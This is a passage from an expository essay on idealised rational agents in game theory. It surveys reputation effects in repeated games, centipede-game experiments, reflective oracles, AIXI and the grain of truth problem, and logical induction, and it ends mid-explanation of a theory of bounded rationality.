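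Kreps and colleagues suppose that Ben has a small credence δ that Anna can only play tit-for-tat. This strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the opponent did in the previous round. Otherwise Anna is rational. If a is 1.5 and b is −1, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If Anna defects when tit-for-tat would cooperate, it becomes common knowledge that she is rational. Both players then defect for the rest of the game and get 0 in each round. By defecting she therefore gains at most 1.5 in total.
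2. Ben can cooperate until Anna defects and then defect for ever. With n rounds left, this gives him n if she is a tit-for-tat player and costs him at most 1 otherwise, so it is worth at least δn − 1.
3. If Anna plays tit-for-tat, her total can never fall more than 2.5 behind Ben's. When enough rounds are left, imitating a tit-for-tat player therefore earns her more than 1.5.

Kreps and colleagues prove that Anna will certainly play tit-for-tat as long as more than (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ rounds are left. They also show that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that is independent of the game's length. This holds in every sequential equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the best available at every point, given beliefs that fit what has happened so far. If we exclude any equilibrium for which some other equilibrium is better for one player and no worse for the other,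 all the defections come in the last 1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ rounds.

| Credence that Anna is a tit-for-tat player | Final rounds in which defection is possible | Rounds of certain cooperation out of 1,000 | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73 | 927 | 9,927 |
| 0.01 | 703 | 297 | 9,297 |
| 0.001 | 7,003 | None guaranteed | 2,997 |
| 0 | All | 0 | 0 |

The true number of defections may be much lower than the formula allows. If Ben were certain that Anna played tit-for-tat, he would defect only in the last round, although the formula would allow defection in the last ten.

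A 1% doubt about Anna therefore reverses the prediction for most of a long game. But if the game has a fixed length and δ shrinks towards 0, play approaches constant defection, because the limit of the equilibria is an equilibrium of the original game. If δ is fixed and the game gets longer, the proportion of rounds with cooperation approaches 1. As with the capsules and ellipsoids, the result depends on how we approach the ideal. A defender of backward induction would have to show that real players' doubts are small compared with the length of their games, not just small.

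Cooperation also depends on the kind of doubt. Kreps and colleagues show that if only one player's payoffs in each round are uncertain, both players still defect throughout. If each thinks the other may enjoy mutual cooperation, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until near the end, but they may also fail to cooperate at all.

Cooperation can be rational even if neither player thinks it likely that Anna is a tit-for-tat player. Suppose that she isn't one, and that Ben knows this, but she isn't sure he knows. She may still imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he may pretend to be deceived, since both profit from it. The same is true if Anna knows that Ben knows, but he is unsure whether she does. In both cases, the players lack common knowledge that Anna isn't a tit-for-tat player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives an everyday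 example of how such knowledge arises. Every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late, while each thinks that nobody else knows. When one of them announces it, it becomes common knowledge. Without something like such an announcement about Anna, cooperation can be rational until near the end.

Doubt about the rules can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

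McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, use the same idea to explain why people pass in the centipede game. If players think there is a small chance that the opponent is an altruist, selfish players may pass early on, and become more likely to stop as the amounts grow. For the game between Anna and Ben, suppose that a known proportion of players are altruists who always pass and that the rest care only about their own money. One equilibrium then gives these chances that a player who reaches each move will pass:

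| Proportion of altruists | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 5% |
| 1% | 100% | 49% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 35% | 14% | 14% |

The 14% figure is 1/7, the point at which a selfish player is indifferent between stopping and passing. In this six-move game, Anna is certain to pass at move 1 if more than one player in 343 is an altruist. Every two extra moves divide that threshold by seven, so in a twenty-move game it is about one in 280 million. Assuming common knowledge that everyone is selfish and rational is therefore a safe simplification for short games among people who are almost certain that the others are selfish and rational, but it is very unsafe for long games.

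### What people do

McKelvey and Palfrey ran the first centipede experiment, and chose the game because they expected the standard theory to do badly in it. *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (2010) analyses their data from four-move games and reports that subjects played ten games in two of the sessions and nine in the third. The experimenters made the structure of the game, the number of games and the payments common knowledge. Even so, only about 5% of McKelvey and Palfrey's subjects stopped at the first move, according to Levitt and colleagues.

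Later studies have mostly produced similar results. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) had anonymous subjects play ten rounds in each version of the game, and found that play moved towards immediate stopping somewhat faster than in the original. According to *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022), backward induction also fails to explain behaviour when the stakes are high or when groups decide. But *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) notes in a summary of the evidence that people mostly stop at once if the total stays the same instead of growing. They seem to pass because they can gain by it, not because they always overlook the option of stopping.

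The main exception is a study of chess players, who are used to reasoning several moves ahead. In *Field Centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69% of highly ranked players stopped at the first move when they played each other, as did all 26 Grandmasters who moved first. In a laboratory experiment, the same researchers had chess players and students play ten games each, against varying opponents. Chess players stopped at once less often when they faced students. When students faced chess players, the backward-induction outcome became ten times as common. The researchers concluded that the result depends on whether players are rational and how rational they think their opponents are.

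Levitt and colleagues repeated the field experiment at two American chess tournaments in 2008, following the original design as closely as they could. The players in each pair sat in separate rooms, and experimenters relayed their moves by instant message. Of the 102 pairs who played the centipede game, 3.9% stopped at the first move. None of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first stopped there. Of the players who reached the last move, 37% passed, which cost them $64 each. A selfish opponent gains on average by passing at move 5 if more than one in seven players would pass at the last move, and 37% is well above that threshold.

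The same players also played Race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, then 30 and so on. Finding this strategy takes backward reasoning but no trust in the opponent's rationality or kindness, because it wins whatever the opponent does. In 57% of pairs, someone reached 10 and then played perfectly. When players could add numbers from 1 to 10, so that the winning totals were 1, 12, 23 and so on, only 13% of pairs solved the game at the first move.

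Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. Two of the fifteen passed at move 6, although no backward reasoning is needed to see that this loses money. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the chess players may have cooperated because they often cooperate at tournaments, such as by agreeing to draw games or share prizes. One Grandmaster said he trusted the other player as a friend.

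The 69% and 3.9% results are hard to reconcile because the experiments were so similar. The players may have differed in how selfish they were or in how selfish they thought others were, and neither study measured common knowledge directly. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's laboratory results are some evidence that play moves towards the ideal outcome as players become more confident of each other's rationality. But the later experiment shows that skill at backward reasoning does not produce that confidence by itself.

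Experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma give the more realistic models some support. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested the theory of Kreps and colleagues directly and found that it predicted behaviour well.

None of these results refutes Aumann's theorem, because it applies only when rationality is common knowledge. An experimenter can announce the rules but can't make the players certain of each other's reasoning. The results do count against using the theorem to predict what ordinary people will do. Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, accepts this and argues that people who share common knowledge are different in kind from us, not just simpler versions of us. He thinks models of such people are still useful, but not for predicting our behaviour.

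In the study by Levitt and colleagues, players who passed at the first move earned an average of $44.85, while stopping would have earned them $4. A rational player who wanted money and knew how the others were likely to play should therefore have passed.

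## Ideal reasoners who must predict each other

The centipede game causes trouble for the assumption that players reason perfectly, because one player can surprise the other. When players move only once and at the same time, neither can surprise the other, but the assumption can still lead to a contradiction.

In matching pennies, Anna and Ben each choose heads or tails. Anna wins $1 if they choose the same side, and Ben wins $1 if they choose different sides. Suppose that each can work out exactly what the other will choose, and makes the best reply to it:

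| Anna | Ben | Winner | Who should have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Anna | Ben |
| Heads | Tails | Ben | Anna |
| Tails | Tails | Anna | Ben |
| Tails | Heads | Ben | Anna |

Whatever they choose, one of them loses despite knowing the other's move, so no pair of moves is possible. Not every game has this problem. In the earlier café and ferry example, Ben sails in the morning and Anna opens early, and each can foresee the other's choice without wanting to change their own.

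Game theorists solve matching pennies by letting the players randomise. If Ben plays heads with probability q, Anna wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails, so she is indifferent only when q is 1/2. The same is true for Ben. The game's only Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is for both to play heads with probability 1/2. But this does not explain how a reasoner would reach this equilibrium, because if Anna expects Ben to toss a coin, she does equally well by tossing one herself or by always playing heads.

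### Players as computing machines

In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) complained that theorists could easily name ten rival notions of equilibrium for games in which moves reveal information. One way to choose between them is to ask how a rational player would reason. In the second part of the paper (1988), Binmore explores what is involved in treating such players as computing machines.

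*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes Binmore's argument that Turing machines cannot be perfectly rational players. Suppose that each player is a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited time and memory, and that the players exchange their complete programs before the game. If Ben's program does not depend on Anna's, she can predict his move by running it. But if his program also predicts her move by running hers, she runs a copy of Ben, which runs a copy of her, and so on, and neither player ever moves. Binmore concluded that a machine cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

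This problem also arises in games where, unlike in matching pennies, perfect prediction involves no contradiction. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Each could correctly predict the other in either case, but two programs that simulate each other would still never reach an answer. The conflict is between perfect prediction and the assumption that the players are computers.

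A cleverer method than simulation would not help, because a program could apply the method to itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted, like the contrary agent described earlier. Giving both players more power would not help either. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program will eventually finish. With one, Anna could predict Ben if he were an ordinary machine, but she could not always predict him if he had a halting oracle too.

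Weaker machines have a similar problem. Nachbar and Zame's *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* considers finite automata, which have a fixed amount of memory. Every strategy that an automaton can follow has a best response that an automaton can also follow, but there may be no automaton that can find that response. A Turing machine can find it, but is more powerful than the players it is reasoning about.

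### Learning to predict an opponent

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game can learn to predict each other without reading each other's programs. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) set out the conditions in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Each player must know their own payoffs, see every move, and maximise expected utility given their beliefs, with later rounds counting for less. Each player's prior beliefs must also contain a grain of truth, meaning they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Play then eventually comes as close as we like to a Nash equilibrium.

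A very small grain is enough. Suppose Ben has a credence of one in a million that Anna always plays heads, and is otherwise sure that she tosses a fair coin. After 20 heads in a row, this credence rises to about 0.51, and after 30 it is above 0.999. If it had started at 0, no number of heads would have raised it.

The difficulty arises because each player's strategy depends on their beliefs about the other. If Anna and Ben each make the best response to their beliefs, each must also give positive probability to the strategy the other chooses. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the strategies in that set. The set of all strategies is too large, because nobody can give positive probability to each of uncountably many strategies.

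*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects for ever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set, so two such players end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever. If we add tit-for-tat, however, the set no longer always contains a best response. After a defection, a patient player facing tit-for-tat should cooperate for one round at a loss to restore cooperation, but no strategy in the set does this.

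In 1997 John Nachbar proved that players in a repeated game generally can't both hold broad beliefs about their opponents and play best responses to those beliefs. For example, suppose Anna and Ben repeatedly play matching pennies, and Anna's best response to her beliefs is a deterministic strategy. Ben could work out her move in each round and play the opposite. His strategy would be a simple modification of hers, so broad beliefs should allow for it. If Ben plays this way, Anna loses every round. But if she learns to predict him, she could win nearly every round by copying his predicted move, so her original strategy was not a best response.

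Wyeth and colleagues list four conditions that, according to Nachbar's theorem, no set of strategies can satisfy together:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the others' moves.
- Caution and symmetry: the set also contains simple modifications of its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- Purity: for every randomising strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that only ever makes moves to which the first gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
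- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

The theorem applies to repeated games in which no single move is always at least as good as the others and choosing after the opponent is better than choosing before. In matching pennies, for example, whoever chooses second can always win.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. Suppose that before the first round, each player's payoffs change by a small random amount drawn from a continuous range. If Anna gets an extra cent for winning with heads, she is indifferent between heads and tails only when 1.01q = 1 − q, where q is the probability that Ben plays heads. That makes q about 0.4975. But Ben does not know about the cent, and nothing in his own payoffs would lead him to choose exactly that probability. If he chooses any other, Anna has a strictly best move, so she has no reason to randomise.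 The same reasoning applies to Ben. Two players who don't randomise either fail to predict each other or pass up the chance to exploit a predictable opponent. For almost every such change in the payoffs, rational players therefore do not learn to predict each other.

### AIXI and the agents it leaves out

The best-known ideal learner is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It is a Bayesian agent that assumes only that some program could generate its environment. In each round it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It starts with some credence in every computable environment, giving more to simpler ones. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long has a weight of 1/2ᴷ, so one that needs 20 bits starts with about a thousand times the weight of one that needs 30.

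AIXI predicts what it will receive next by averaging over all these hypotheses:

P(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a)

Here e is the next observation and reward, h is the history so far, a is the action, and w(ν | h) is the agent's credence in environment ν after that history. AIXI then chooses the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

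AIXI itself is not computable, because some of the programs it considers run for ever without producing their next output, and no program can identify all of them. An environment that contains another AIXI is therefore not computable either, so it is not among AIXI's hypotheses. If Anna and Ben are both AIXI, neither has a grain of truth about the other. They might still learn to play well, but Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not guarantee it.

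Adding AIXI to the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that averaged over the larger set would generally fall outside that set too. Leike and colleagues call this typical because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. AIXI is a consistent ideal for a lone agent in a computable world, but under the theory that agent cannot suppose that any other agent is ideal.

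### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way to put ideal reasoners and their opponents on the same level. Their reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about machines, including machines that use the oracle themselves. Each question asks whether a machine M outputs 1 with probability above p. If M always finishes and outputs either 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

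- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

The third rule prevents the usual contradiction. Consider a contrary machine that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.8, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let p be that probability. If p were above 0.8, the oracle would always answer yes, and the machine would never output 1. If p were below 0.8, the oracle would always answer no, and the machine would always output 1. So p must be exactly 0.8, which means the oracle answers yes 20% of the time.

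The machine is in the same position as Alice, whose boss promoted only people with a low enough credence in their own promotion. With perfect introspection, there was no credence she could have in her promotion. But the machine's probability can be exactly 0.8, because the oracle never reveals the exact value. Questions about slightly higher and lower numbers can only narrow it down.

To play a game, an agent needs to ask only whether one move is better than another. In matching pennies, let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. Each player builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability

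(value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2

and plays heads if the oracle answers that this is above 1/2. Let a and b be the probabilities that Anna and Ben play heads. For Anna, heads is worth b and tails 1 − b, so her machine outputs 1 with probability b. For Ben, heads is worth 1 − a and tails a, so his machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. The solution then follows in three steps:

1. If b is above 1/2, the oracle tells Anna to play heads, so a is 1. Ben's machine then never outputs 1, so he plays tails and b is 0, which is a contradiction.
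2. If b is below 1/2, Anna plays tails, so a is 0. Ben then plays heads and b is 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So b is 1/2. By similar reasoning, a is 1/2 too.

Each player asks the oracle which move is better, and the oracle answers at random when the moves are equally good. The randomness therefore comes from the oracle, not from a player's decision to toss a coin. In Death in Damascus, the man would likewise go to whichever of the two cities the oracle named, although he would still have no reason to prefer it.

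Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in any game where each player makes one choice, players who use a reflective oracle in this way play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. The two drivers on the narrow road have three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each picks a side at random with equal probability. All three fit the rules, so the one they play depends on their reflective oracle.

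### Why such an oracle exists

It is not obvious that an oracle can satisfy these rules for every machine at once. For a single question, the proof is short. Suppose that M asks the oracle only about its own probability of outputting 1 and the number p, and asks at most a fixed number of times. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, and f(x) the resulting probability that M outputs 1. Since f is continuous, there are three possibilities:

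- If f(0) is at most p, the oracle can always answer no.
- If f(1) is at least p, the oracle can always answer yes.
- Otherwise, f starts above p and ends below it, so at some value of x it must equal p. The oracle can then answer yes with that probability.

When infinitely many machines can make queries about each other, the answers must be consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that consistent answers exist, using a fixed-point theorem by Shizuo Kakutani that Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions in 1952. Under certain conditions, if a rule assigns to each point in a region a set of points in the same region, at least one point must belong to its own set.

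Each point here is a complete list of probabilities, giving the chance that the oracle answers yes to each question and the chance that each machine outputs 1. The rule assigns to each list the set of lists allowed in response to it. An allowed list must follow the oracle's three rules and agree with the next step of each machine's computation. For example, if a machine is about to toss a fair coin, its chance of outputting 1 must be the average of its chances after heads and after tails. If it is about to consult the oracle, the average is weighted by the chances of a yes and a no. A list that belongs to its own set therefore describes an oracle and a collection of machines that are all consistent with each other.

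The theorem requires each set to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed lists is also allowed. The oracle needs randomness to meet this requirement. When a probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer yes with any probability from 0 to 1. If it could answer yes only with probability 0 or 1, the set would have a gap between them, and the theorem would not apply. The contrary machine shows that no oracle without randomness would work. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, and equilibria need randomness for the same reason.

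### Beliefs that include other ideal agents

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to give AIXI-like agents a grain of truth. Their agents consider every environment that a machine can generate with coin tosses and the oracle. This includes all the computable environments and many others. The best response to beliefs about these environments is also something that such a machine can carry out:

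1. Some machines may never finish, so their probabilities need not add up to 1. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs for ever, the oracle can treat its probability of outputting 1 as any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5. An agent can find this number as precisely as it likes by asking whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4, and so on.
2. A machine with the oracle can average all the hypotheses, so the average is itself one of the hypotheses.
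3. To choose between two actions, the agent asks the oracle which has the higher expected value. An ordinary computer might compare two equal values to more and more decimal places without ever finishing, but the oracle always answers.

The agent is therefore no more powerful than the environments it considers, and its hypotheses include environments that contain other agents of the same kind.

The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but not how to find one. Leike and colleagues describe a program that approximates one in stages. At stage k it assigns trial answers to the first k questions, using probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the machines those questions are about for k steps and checks whether the answers break the rules for a reflective oracle. If it can't extend the trial answers to the next stage, it goes back and tries others. The answers converge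 to those of a reflective oracle, which makes that oracle limit-computable. But the program gives no bound on how close its current answers are, because a machine may take a million steps to reveal a contradiction and so overturn an answer that hadn't changed since the tenth stage.

Agents whose priors contain a grain of truth can still miss better strategies if they don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Anna and Ben play matching pennies without knowing it. Anna repeats heads, heads, tails, and Ben always plays heads, so Anna wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but neither finds out, because each has a prior on which any departure from the routine will probably lead to a reward of 0 for ever. Both are still maximising expected utility, and each gives positive probability to the truth.

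Agents that explore more can avoid this trap. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current credences, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable game, if all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1. The result covers only situations that arise in play, because the agents need not learn what would happen after moves nobody makes.

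Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2016 paper, say that the earlier work did not correctly state or prove a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They solve it by constructing a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and a mixture that gives positive weight to every strategy in the set. If the players know the payoffs of a computable repeated game and use this mixture as their beliefs about each other, play almost certainly gets, and stays, arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. They also extend the oracle to games with more than two moves and show that some of these oracles are limit-computable too. The result for unknown games still requires Thompson sampling.

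Nachbar's theorem does not apply to their set of strategies, because the set violates purity. Suppose we number all the machines. One strategy in the set asks the oracle in round t what machine t would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, so in at least one round the opposing strategy makes a move that the deterministic one would never make. In matching pennies, Ben can no longer beat Anna by working out her move and doing the opposite, because when her options are equally good, her move depends on an answer that the oracle has not yet given.

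The way around Foster and Young's argument is less satisfying. There are only countably many computable payoffs, so the theory almost certainly doesn't cover a payoff drawn from a continuous range. For the payoffs it does cover, the oracle can make the values of Anna's two moves exactly equal. For example, if both players know that she gets an extra cent for winning with heads, the oracle's answers will lead Ben to play heads with probability 1/2.01, which keeps her indifferent. Foster and Young objected that nothing in Ben's own reasoning would lead him to that figure, and this is still true.

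### Agents that also predict themselves

The agents described so far form beliefs about their environment but choose their own actions freely. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that also predict their own actions. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the paper uses reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among these hypotheses.

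This changes how the agents play. If Anna thinks that she and Ben may be running similar programs, her choice is evidence about his. Meulemans and colleagues show that a preference for simple hypotheses encourages this belief, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. Their agents act on this evidence, as evidential decision theory recommends, and need not reach a Nash equilibrium.

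The difference is clearest in a prisoner's dilemma between identical copies. Take the payoffs used earlier: 1 each if both cooperate, 0 each if both defect, and otherwise 1.5 for the defector and −1 for the other. If Anna believes that her copy will make the same choice as her with probability p, then

EU(cooperate) = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

EU(defect) = 1.5(1 − p)

Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents would defect for any value of p, because they use causal decision theory, which doesn't take this kind of evidence into account.

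Both theories use reflective oracles to make it consistent for ideal agents to predict each other, but they recommend opposite choices. Consistency alone therefore doesn't determine how ideal agents would play. A theorist also has to settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, or give some other reason to prefer one kind of agent.

### What the repair gives up

The original ideal was a player who knows what the others will do and makes the best reply, but a player with a reflective oracle knows at most how likely each move is. In matching pennies, giving up certainty about moves is a small loss, because the contradiction had already ruled it out. In the drivers' game the players lose nothing, since one oracle leads both to keep left and lets each be certain that the other will.

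Giving up computability is more serious. Binmore's complaint was that no machine could be perfectly rational, and a reflective oracle is not a machine. Leike and colleagues point out that no program can reproduce one exactly, although it is too weak to serve as a halting oracle. Computable approximations exist, but players who use them can't tell how far they are from the ideal. The convergence theorems apply to players who use the completed oracle, so we can't use them to work out how well two programs would play after a billion steps of the search.

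The players must also share the same oracle. Suppose Anna's oracle would lead both drivers to keep left, and Ben's would lead both to keep right. Both oracles fully satisfy the rules for oracles, but Anna keeps left, Ben keeps right, and they crash. Wyeth and colleagues admit that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify, but suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Two programs that ran the same search would also approach the same oracle, but this would not explain why rational strangers had chosen the same search. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether reflective oracles are the only good solution to the grain of truth problem.

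Reflective oracles make Nash equilibrium compatible with unlimited reasoning. The equilibria are the same as before, and the players reach them by maximising expected utility. But an agent with a reflective oracle is a different ideal from a very fast computer. Giving an agent more and more computing power does not turn it into one with a reflective oracle, unless it also happens to use the same method of approximation as its opponents.

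A more modest repair needs no oracle. In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi showed that players can seem to randomise because each has small private reasons that the others can't see. Suppose Anna wins $2 for matching on heads and $1 for matching on tails, while Ben still wins $1 whenever they differ. In equilibrium, Anna plays heads with probability 1/2 and Ben with probability 1/3. Now give each player a private bonus for playing heads, equally likely to be any amount between −e and e dollars. Each simply makes the better move given their own bonus, and the other sees only how often this turns out to be heads:

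| Largest bonus | How often Anna plays heads | How often Ben plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 57.1% | 35.7% |
| 10 cents | 51.7% | 33.4% |
| 1 cent | 50.2% | 33.3% |
| None (equilibrium) | 50% | 33.3% |

These players are consistent and fairly realistic, and their behaviour approaches the equilibrium as the bonuses shrink. But this depends on the bonuses being new each time. If Anna keeps the same bonus for a thousand rounds, Ben can learn from her moves which side it favours and start to win. She then has to change her play to stop him, and they are back in the situation Foster and Young described.

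## Agents that cannot know all logical truths

Players with a reflective oracle can reason about each other without limit, but real reasoners often lack the time to work out even ordinary mathematical facts. The ideal theory is little help to them. In the earlier bet on a remote digit of π, for example, its only recommendation is to compute the digit.

A theory that requires coherence rules out having a credence of 1/2 that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 1. *Logical Induction* points out that if the digit is a 7, for example, a coherent agent must be as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

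### How long the ideal would take

Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagined a computer that checks one line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Checking about 140 independent beliefs for consistency would take it more than 20 billion years. Each further belief doubles the number of lines, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more beliefs. Cherniak roughly estimated that a human mind contains 2.3 million items, counting words, facts, memories and goals.

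Truth tables are slow, and programs can often check much larger sets of claims with faster methods. But nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Checking consistency is NP-hard, so if a widely held conjecture is right, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. At a million steps a second, a method that takes n³ steps solves a problem of size 60 in about a fifth of a second, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 36,500 years.

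Updating credences is hard for a similar reason. An agent that gives a credence to every combination of answers to 30 yes-or-no questions needs about a billion numbers, and may have to revise all of them when it learns something new. According to *Humility and Complexity* (Greco 2025), George Cooper proved in 1990 that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the resulting probabilities to within a guaranteed margin is also NP-hard.

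### Behaving as if one had done the calculation

The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford think that intractability is no threat to rational explanations of behaviour. Birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics, and people may likewise behave as if they had done calculations that they never do. van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, consider five things this could mean, and argue that none of them avoids the problem:

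- People reach the ideal answer by a physical process that isn't computation. But we know of no physical process that solves NP-hard problems quickly. Researchers have claimed that soap bubbles and folding proteins do so, but the claims have not held up.
- People compute the answer unconsciously. But NP-hardness is a property of the problem, so it limits unconscious methods as much as conscious ones.
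- Evolution or learning did the work in advance. But people can face an unlimited variety of new situations, and nothing could have stored an answer for each.
- People use heuristics, which are quick but sometimes give a different answer. In that case the heuristic describes what people do, and the ideal theory makes the wrong prediction in infinitely many cases.
- People approximate the ideal answer. This is informative only if there is a limit to how far off they can be, and staying within such a limit may itself be intractable.

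Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that theorists should revise the ideal until people could compute it. Their argument is strongest against theories meant to cover every case, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. A quick method may still agree with the ideal in all the cases people usually meet, which would be enough for an economist predicting how wine growers insure their vines. Van Rooij and colleagues could accept this, because a theory limited to those cases would be a revised theory.

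In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) had already rejected the comparison between ideal agents and ideal gases. He thought a better comparison in many situations was with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. If the best choice depends on whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has proved or disproved, a real person will do no better than chance. Cherniak suggested that theorists overlook such failures because they can't identify the best choice either.

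He proposed a weaker requirement, that an agent make some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences that seem useful to it. We would use psychology to find out which inferences are easy enough to expect. The requirement is realistic, but too vague to determine what credence someone should have in an unproved theorem.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* offers a precise alternative, in which a reasoner's credences are market prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The method needs a formal language for claims about numbers and programs, and a slow process that adds to a list of proved theorems each day. Every day the reasoner sets prices at which traders can buy or sell.

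The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficient if a program can compute its strategy in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. The usual Dutch book argument allows a bookmaker with any level of ability, but under this definition someone who has secretly computed a digit of π can profit from a single bet without showing that the reasoner is irrational.

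Suppose the price of "the nth decimal digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents as n grew. A trader who sold one share in each claim would receive 30 cents per share and pay out $1 on about a tenth of them. The trader would earn an average of 20 cents a share, so the trader's profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 10 cents, assuming that no efficient program can predict the digits.

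The pricing algorithm combines many traders into one and finds prices at which this combined trader has nothing to gain by trading. It includes more traders each day, so it eventually defends against all of them.

Logical inductors become coherent in the limit, where their credences approach 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. They also learn patterns before anyone proves them. For example, the claims "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" cannot both be true. A reasoner that was coherent only in the limit could be certain of both until it ran the program, but a logical inductor learns to avoid this over a long series of similar cases.

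On any particular day, however, a logical inductor's credences may be badly incoherent. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that the algorithm wastes computing power, that it does not decide what to think about, and that the known bounds on how soon it improves are poor. The criterion also allows any finite number of mistakes. A logical inductor would still satisfy it if we replaced its prices for the first million days with arbitrary ones, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a limited time. Someone who lives to 80 has about 29,000 days, so the criterion could never show that any of their credences was irrational.

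Logical inductors are therefore consistent, more realistic agents whose credences approach coherence. Coherence is a limit property, like the one in the example of the growing spheres, and no computable agent at the end of the series has it. We can calculate how close a sphere of a given size is to the limit, but we can learn almost nothing from the theory about how close a reasoner is after a given number of days.

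### Hypotheses that keep their promises

Credences in mathematical claims don't by themselves determine a choice. Oesterheld and colleagues developed a theory of choice for agents with limited computing power. The agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent makes its own choice and estimates its own reward. To be boundedly rational in their sense, it must satisfy two conditions:

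- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It rejects hypotheses only for a good reason. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The total by which the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises must grow without limit.

Suppose each round offers a choice between a binary digit of π, further along each time, and a sure payment of x, which varies from round to round. The conditions lead to sensible betting in three steps:

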